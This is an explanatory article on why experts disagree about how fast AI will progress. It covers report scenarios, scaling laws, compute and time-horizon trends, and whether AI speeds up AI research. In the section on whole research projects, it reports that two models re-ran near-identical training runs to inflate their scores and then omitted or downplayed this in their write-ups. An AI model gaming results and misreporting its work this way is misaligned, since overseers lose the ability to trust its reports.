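# Will AI progress be slow, rapid or extremely rapid? Why experts disagree about the next few years

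## The three speeds in the International AI Safety Report and the scenarios that followed

General-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and includes the models behind chatbots and coding agents, has improved quickly. In 2019 the most advanced language model, GPT-2, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph and sometimes failed to count to ten. Five years later, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the best models could hold long conversations, write short computer programs and score highly on university entrance exams. Specialists disagree about whether progress over the next few years will continue at this pace, slow down sharply or become much faster. The answer matters to governments because they have to prepare rules and safety measures before they know what the systems will be able to do.

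The International AI Safety Report is an official attempt to record that disagreement. It began in November 2023 at the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, where the countries present, the EU and the UN agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became its chair, and the British government provided the secretariat. About 30 countries nominated members of an advisory panel. An interim version with 75 contributing experts came out in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 with 96 contributors and a second in February 2026 with more than 100. Each edition synthesizes existing research and makes no policy recommendations. The writers had full control of the content. Bengio has final responsibility for the report, but its wording need not match his personal views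 or those of any other contributor or government.

### How the wording changed

The three speeds first appeared in the interim version of the report. Bengio wrote that experts "variously support the possibility" of capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". According to the summary, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely.

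Section 1.3 of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), on capabilities in coming years, begins with the same three speeds and adds that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". This is a stronger claim than the one made in 2024, because expert disagreement alone could mean that some experts have misread the evidence. If the evidence supports every path, well-informed people can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, and policymakers, as Bengio concluded, have to plan for all three.

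Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shared early test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a chair's note about them. The results came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. On several of the hardest benchmarks in programming, abstract reasoning and science, o3 did significantly better than any earlier model, and on some it beat many human experts. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many others had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio took this as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", but pointed out that nobody had yet published anything about o3's performance in real-world use. The note lends support to the two faster speeds, but Section 1.3 still includes the slow one as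 a possibility.

### The question on which experts divide

Most of the recent gains had come from scaling, which means using more data and more compute (the computing resources needed to train and run AI) with broadly the same methods. Developers had also raised algorithmic efficiency, so that training needed less compute to reach a given level of performance. The main question in Section 1.3 is whether more of this would be enough. That depends partly on whether companies can keep finding the chips, electricity, data and money, which Bengio judged likely until about 2030. The deeper dispute is over how much the extra resources would improve AI.

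Those who expect a lot from scaling point to scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and its compute, data or size. These had held while training compute grew by factors of a million to a billion. Scale had also removed limitations that once looked serious. The earliest GPT model, for example, could write only the occasional coherent paragraph. They think further scaling, with some refining and combining of existing techniques, could produce systems that perform at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks.

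Sceptics reply that deep learning, the method behind all these models, is weak in common sense, causal reasoning and understanding of the physical world, and that making models bigger does not fix this. They also suspect that models rely heavily on memorised patterns. In one example from Section 1.3, a model trained on text that names Olaf Scholz as Germany's ninth Chancellor may still fail when asked who the ninth Chancellor was. If fixing these weaknesses takes conceptual breakthroughs, progress could be slow, because breakthroughs are rare and hard to forecast. Engineers would then have to make each breakthrough work with existing hardware and software, which could add years.

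Both camps can accept the same scaling curve. The best-known scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next word in a text. It does not predict when a particular skill will appear, or how much better guesses will help with a long, messy job. It is also a pattern in past data that may not hold beyond the range researchers have observed. The evidence that scaling improves next-word prediction is therefore strong, but the evidence about how fast AI will progress, which is what the camps dispute, is a good deal weaker.

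By January 2025 there was also a third possibility, because developers had begun to give trained models more inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer, so that it could write out intermediate steps first. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) added a short supplement, called a "Key Update", to the *International AI Safety Report* because a yearly publication could no longer keep up with the field. They attributed many of the year's biggest gains to this extra computing power and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, and fewer to building larger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 2,500 expert-level questions, models from early 2024 had answered less than 5% correctly, and by August 2025 the best answered about 26% correctly.

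That result did not fully support either camp, because it took more than larger training runs but did not require the departure from deep learning that the sceptics were waiting for. The sceptics still had some evidence on their side. Bengio and colleagues cited a finding that the scores of such reasoning models could fall by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions.

Section 1.3 doesn't specify which answer goes with which speed. The natural reading is that progress will be slow if it needs breakthroughs and rapid if scaling succeeds. Extremely rapid progress seems to need something more, and the obvious candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. Bengio found little research on that possibility in January 2025.

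### What "pace" can mean

Section 1.3 gives figures for the growth of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, but no numerical thresholds separating slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged developments since January 2025 largely consistent with the rapid trajectories of the first. That judgment may well be right, but without thresholds, readers cannot check it or tell what would have counted as extremely rapid.

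Part of the trouble is that "pace" can mean the level AI reaches by a given date, the rate of improvement, or whether that rate is rising. Two people may agree on the rate over the past five years and still disagree about the level in 2030, because one expects the rate to change.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on how it is measured. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out a task over many steps, using tools and with little human help. Researchers often measure them by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the hours a human expert would need. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year, it grows by one hour in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The gain in hours accelerates even though the rate of doubling is steady. Forecasters mostly count doublings, so they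 usually use "acceleration" to mean that the doublings come faster.

The speed of adoption is separate from all of these. Bengio and colleagues described how coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of physicians. A hospital may therefore see little change during a period of very fast technical progress. Firms can also keep finding uses for existing models long after the models have stopped improving.

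### Four scenarios for 2030

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced the three speeds with four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They also replaced "the coming months and years" with a fixed date, 2030, and described what AI could do by then in each scenario. The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which based them on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025.

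If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do a range of tasks that would take a person hours, but they still make false statements, need detailed prompting and review, and lose track of what they are doing on longer tasks. Progress could stall because larger training runs and reasoning methods stop producing gains, compute runs short, investors pull out, or researchers find no major new algorithm. Passenger aircraft speeds followed a similar pattern, rising from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots. Hobbs and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt this scenario: disappointing scaling would still probably bring some improvement, and judging by the past, researchers will find at least some useful algorithms in five years.

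If progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants for well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. They can use a computer, browse the web and deal with other people to a limited extent on a user's behalf. Their memory improves, but they remain poor at learning new skills, and robots work mostly in controlled places such as factories and laboratories. Existing methods mature, each round of scaling yields less than developers hoped, and lower returns make investors more careful. A similar slowdown happened in antibiotics, where a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s ended once the existing discovery methods had yielded their easiest finds.

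In the "Progress continues" scenario, the gains from 2025 to 2030 are as remarkable as those from 2020 to 2025. AI systems are like expert collaborators that complete many digital tasks that would take a professional about a month, while people set the direction and the limits. The systems learn on the job to some extent and handle some physical tasks outside controlled settings. This requires compute and data to keep growing without hitting a hard limit before 2030, and developers to overcome many of today's weaknesses by extending current methods or inventing new ones. The analogue for this scenario is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades.

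If progress accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and resemble human remote workers. They pursue broad goals, revise them when circumstances change, and learn continually. On the OECD's nine capability scales, 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 stood at 2 or 3. In this scenario, AI reaches 5 on seven scales but 4 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Continued scaling, algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI in building AI together drive the acceleration. The analogue is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 as new techniques appeared. Hobbs and colleagues sketched an even more speculative variant, superintelligence, in which AI exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks.

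The four analogues show that real technologies have followed each of these curves. They are no evidence about which one AI is on.

Unlike Section 1.3, Hobbs and colleagues gave numbers for each scenario. They took the length of task that AI systems could complete at least half the time in 2025, measured by how long a human expert needs, and projected it to mid-2030 under a different assumption for each scenario. For driving, the measure is how long a car runs without human intervention.

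| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software engineering | Web navigation | Autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Progress continues | Doublings keep their current rate | 24 days | 14 days | 1 day |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | 1 day |

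Small differences in the assumed acceleration lead to very different task lengths in under five years. If the first doubling takes seven months, roughly the trend for software tasks, and the rate stays constant, there are eight doublings in 56 months and the task length grows 256-fold. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, there are fewer than five, and the growth is about 25-fold. If each takes 10% less time, there are fifteen, and the growth is more than 30,000-fold, over a thousand times as much as in the slowest case. This last assumption cannot hold for long, because the doubling times would add up to no more than 70 months, by which point the task length would be infinite.

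One of the figures was out of date almost immediately. The evaluation organisation METR put the 50% time horizon for software engineering at about 12 hours as of February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, according to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). That is three times the level the stalled scenario gives for 2030. Progress could still stall later, and Hobbs and colleagues explicitly allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a halt, but for software the halt would now have to come at a higher level than the one they described.

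They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The experts they consulted expected performance in 2030 to be in line with slower or continued progress, though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought the accelerated scenario or even superintelligence was possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would reach human capabilities even within decades. Bengio and colleagues likewise found "little expert consensus" on which trajectory is most likely.

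### The British government's three trajectories

GO-Science, the UK's Government Office for Science, published its own scenarios in June 2026, updating a set it first developed in 2023. It went back to three speeds, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and beats them in certain domains. If it takes off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scenarios are named for rates of progress but defined by levels of capability, so they still somewhat mix the two meanings of pace, but a reader in 2030 can at least check which definition fits the AI of the time.

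GO-Science's take-off scenario corresponds fairly well to the OECD's accelerated scenario. The two ranges differ at the slow end, where GO-Science has no plateau. One of its key findings is that capabilities will continue to increase, and that even after a marked slowdown, developers could still gain something from better ways of building AI into products. GO-Science was writing some months after the OECD's cut-off date and had the newer time-horizon results, which may explain part of the difference.

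GO-Science also treats adoption as a separate uncertainty, which splits the three trajectories into five scenarios. Two of them have the same slowdown in capabilities. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and the economic effect is small. In "Open Frontier", many do, and considerable numbers of workers lose their jobs.

Neither the OECD's scenarios nor the British ones are predictions. GO-Science did not estimate how likely its scenarios were, and it left out UK government intervention so that officials could test their policies against each one.

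## Evidence from trends in computing power, algorithms and capabilities

### What scaling laws show

Developers measure how well a language model predicts the next word with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. In the 2025 edition, Bengio illustrated scaling laws with work by Hoffmann and colleagues from 2022, who fitted this formula to a large set of training runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

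L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write. The fitted exponents α and β were about 0.34 and 0.28, so halving the second term takes about eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much compute.

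Diminishing returns are part of the scaling law, but a small drop in loss can still matter a lot because some abilities appear only once models reach a certain size. For example, once language models were big enough, they could add large numbers if the user asked them to work step by step.

Theorists have proposed explanations for scaling laws, but no established principle guarantees that the laws will hold in larger training runs, and some of them are based on few data points. Bengio said that nobody had scientifically established that the laws had stopped holding either, despite news reports that they had.

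The newest data suggest that scaling is not breaking down. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The second figure covers less than a year of models, and progress on code may not match progress on other text. The scaling law could also be unchanged, because it relates loss to compute and data, and OpenAI may have used more of both or found better methods.

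### How fast the inputs grow

According to Bengio, training compute for leading models had grown about 4x a year since 2010. Training data had grown around 10x every three years, or a little over 2x a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved roughly every eight months since 2012, which amounts to an improvement in algorithmic efficiency of about 3x a year.

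Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". If a developer has four times as much compute as a year earlier and its methods are three times as efficient, it can do what would have taken twelve times as much compute with the old methods. Faster growth in one factor can make up for slower growth in the other. If compute growth dropped to 2x a year and efficiency growth rose to 6x, effective compute would still grow 12x. But efficiency growth depends partly on compute, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

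Small differences in the period covered greatly change projections of training compute. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues gave two figures for its growth by 2030, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold. Both fit a rate of 5x a year, which gives 125-fold growth over three years and 3,125-fold over five.

Shortages of electricity, chips, data or money could end this growth before 2030. Bengio estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. One company had already bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, so power looked manageable. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, but one analysis found that manufacturers could still supply enough chips by 2030 for a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while the trend required only 10,000 times. The time it takes to move information between so many chips is a less certain obstacle. Some estimates put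 that limit as low as 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run, the same size the trend would reach in 2030.

Developers could use up the human-written text on the internet by 2030. Images, video and other material might support training runs a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's, but this range is too wide to be very informative. Model-generated text helps most in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers.

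Money may be the tightest limit. The computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.35x a year, so most of the 4x annual growth in compute came from buying more chips. If that pattern holds, spending has to roughly triple every year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that continuing this growth past 2030 would cost trillions of dollars and predicted that compute growth would slow then.

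### Did compute grow as projected?

Bengio wrote that if training compute grew 4x a year, developers would be training systems with roughly 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026. This implied training runs of around 2 × 10^27 operations, based on outside estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. OpenAI has never published the GPT-4 figure, and the estimates could be wrong by a factor of five.

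Most of Anthropic's models used far less than that. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The data show that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. That is at most about five times the estimate for GPT-4 and a twentieth of the projection. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Bengio's projection was for the largest systems, so it may still prove right for a few of them.

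Chip sales give some reason to expect slower growth in computing power. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers devote a rising share of their chips to them.

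Yet the models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4. Bengio expected a 27-fold efficiency gain by the end of 2026. Combined with five times the compute, that would give an effective gain of 135-fold, compared with 2,700-fold if compute had grown as projected. Either efficiency improved much faster than 3x a year, or much of the progress came from methods that the efficiency figure does not capture. Kaplan says that the growth in capabilities in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic is the only source for its training figures, but they make a shortage of chips a weaker reason to expect slow progress than it seemed in 2025. The shortage is still relevant, because Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

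Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the difference. It comes after the initial training, so the loss figures do not reflect it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The initial training has kept improving too. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

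### Time horizons

Loss and compute are measures of what goes into a model and how well it predicts text. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure what an AI agent can do. METR first assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. It paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six attempts per task, with generally the same instructions as the humans. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results:

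log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly its success rate drops as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter because the agent succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on all of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

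*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Later models strengthened the case for a speed-up. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings, would have taken more than four years at the old rate. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the horizon doubled about every five months. If the best models were still at 4 minutes in March 2024, it doubled about every three months.

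Part of this rise was easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings since GPT-4 fall in this easy range. Nguyen and Fithian still did not dispute that growth has been exponential.

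The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the hard tasks in the suite. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such problems matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best human professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort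 the doubling time.

In November 2026 METR released a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is ten times the task length that the OECD's stalled scenario gives for software in 2030.

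### Two broader measures

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Like METR's method, it estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. It has no natural unit such as hours, which lets it cover more kinds of test but makes a score harder to interpret. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

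*METR Time Horizons* reports that this index also shows a speed-up in early 2024, when its growth rate roughly doubled. A second speed-up may have begun around October 2025. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since then as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

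Lewis (2026) objected to all such comparisons in *General capability*. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has this property. Five points at the top of Epoch's index may be a larger or smaller improvement than five points in the middle, so a steeper line does not prove that capability itself is growing faster. Lewis is right, but the objection applies equally to claims that progress is slowing down. It is also weaker against measures with a practical meaning, such as whether a client would accept the work.

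The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to its developer, Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%. Even the lower figure is about eight times the original best, on work that a simple program cannot grade, although the best agent still fell short on more than half of the projects.

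### The case that scaling is not enough

By late 2026 many sceptics emphasised that models do much worse at work whose quality is hard to check. They put less weight on memorisation, poor causal reasoning and diminishing returns.

Mathematics has done the most damage to the memorisation argument:

- In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
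- In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, found with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- Also in November, an AI-generated proof from OpenAI established that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, where many researchers had expected 2, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*.
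- In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

The models cannot have memorised these proofs, because the proofs did not exist before. People did contribute to the work. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even so, it is no longer plausible that these systems only recombine familiar solutions.

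The proofs provide less evidence about diminishing returns. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes solution took about a hundred years of agent time. Developers can evidently use inference-time compute to get results that training alone did not deliver, but they need a lot of it.

The proofs also don't answer the argument about work that is hard to check, because mathematics is the easiest subject to check. In reinforcement learning, a proof checker or a software test can show immediately whether the model succeeded, but nothing comparable exists for choosing a good research direction. METR's November tests included work of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did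 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped write both editions of the International AI Safety Report, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the most quantitative version of the case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and compared them with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' own estimates work out at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

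These ratios probably overstate the gap. The larger number in each is a conversion, not a METR measurement. Some real requests may also be impossible, as Naam acknowledged. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no system can reach 80% at any length. Still, METR would expect a gap in this direction. Its tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire with no background could do in two hours, while an experienced employee draws on years of context. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its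 index.

Models can be weak at such work and still be improving quickly. METR rated evaluation designs from the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use. The trends there were similarly exponential, though the horizons differed widely.

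According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, leading systems also had trouble with simpler tasks. They could miscount the things shown in a picture, make mistakes about physical space, or fail to recover from a simple error partway through a long job. Error recovery has clearly improved, since agents could not otherwise complete week-long software tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already attributed much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Coding tasks and proofs do not test object counting, spatial reasoning or causal reasoning about the physical world, so that part of the sceptics' case is about as strong as before. Judgement has improved somewhat, but there is no reliable estimate of how fast, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

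## Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research

### The feedback loop

Most forecasts of extremely rapid progress, including the OECD's accelerated scenario, depend on AI taking over the work of improving AI. Today, researchers at AI companies think of possible improvements, write code to try them, test them on small models and build the ones that work into the next large model. When AI does part of this work, the company finds improvements sooner, so the next model is better or arrives earlier. That model is also better at research, which shortens the wait for the one after it. The full version of this loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is called recursive self-improvement.

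Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress may not accelerate. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If every generation requires the same amount of research, the following ones take 8 months, then a little over 5, then under 4. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so later generations may require more research. If each requires 1.5 times as much as the last, development time stays at 12 months, and if each requires twice as much, it gets longer. So people can agree that AI helps with research and still disagree about whether that help grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

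Even a very capable AI researcher needs compute for experiments. If a company has ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, it can think of ten times as many experiments but cannot run them all. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten a training run that takes three months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added this training time to its model in 2026, which lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a very fast take-off.

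Research judgement matters more when compute is scarce, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. If AI develops good judgement, it can partly make up for the shortage. If it doesn't, people have to keep choosing the direction of research, and the loop of AI improving AI can go only as fast as they do. Unless they can trust the AI's own account of its results, they also have to review its work, which takes longer as the output grows.

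### What a partial speed-up is worth

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose s is 10. If f is 26%, a 100-day project takes 76.6 days, a speed-up of about 1.3x, and 74 of those days go to work that AI leaves unchanged. If f is 90%, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3x. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be at most 1.35x in the first case and 10x in the second.

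Nobody has measured f or s well. Epoch AI has begun to measure f with a list of over sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they can do more of the tasks that AI has sped up, so they may gain somewhat more than the formula implies.

Faster research also speeds up AI progress by less than it speeds up research, because progress depends on compute too. At the rates Bengio gave in 2025, effective compute grew 12x a year. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, algorithmic efficiency would grow 9x a year instead of 3x, and effective compute would grow 36x. Effective compute would then double only about 1.4 times as often as before. To double the overall pace without faster growth in compute, algorithmic research would have to go more than three times as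 fast. The required speedup is smaller if algorithms contribute a larger share of progress, as Kaplan's data from Anthropic suggest.

### Early experiments with engineers and developers

By 2024, AI agents were good at short research engineering tasks. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues gave agents and 61 human experts the same seven tasks, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans narrowly won, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could try out solutions more than ten times as fast, but they gained less from extra time. Most research projects take weeks or months, so the two-hour result was weak evidence of how much AI could speed them up.

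One trial found that AI could even slow people down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned whether 16 developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The tools are now far out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

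METR (2026), which ran the trial, did a follow-up but could not determine how much had changed. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, so the study probably lost the developers AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The AI Futures Project put the measured speed-up at 1.04x to 1.2x. METR considered its data unreliable and thought the true effect was probably larger than a year earlier.

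### Tests of whole research projects

Two tests in 2026 came closer to measuring whether AI can do research by itself, which is what matters for the feedback loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The benchmark for success was a recent human method, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and analyse the results.

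Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and the improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. As long as models do this, people have to check all their work, so human review remains a serious bottleneck.

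Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known good idea as well as coming up with their own.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on them. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but these graders rejected both pieces of work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team argued that most earlier tests had covered only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, which made full automation look closer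 than it was.

Three research questions are a very small sample, and the Epoch AI test was demanding because its target was a human idea that had worked, and many human ideas don't. Still, the tests are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace researchers. They are much weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up research, because a company's researchers can supervise the AI instead of leaving it alone for six days. They can choose the question, stop an unpromising attempt and hand over only the engineering, which the agents in the Kirgis study did well.

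### What Anthropic's figures show

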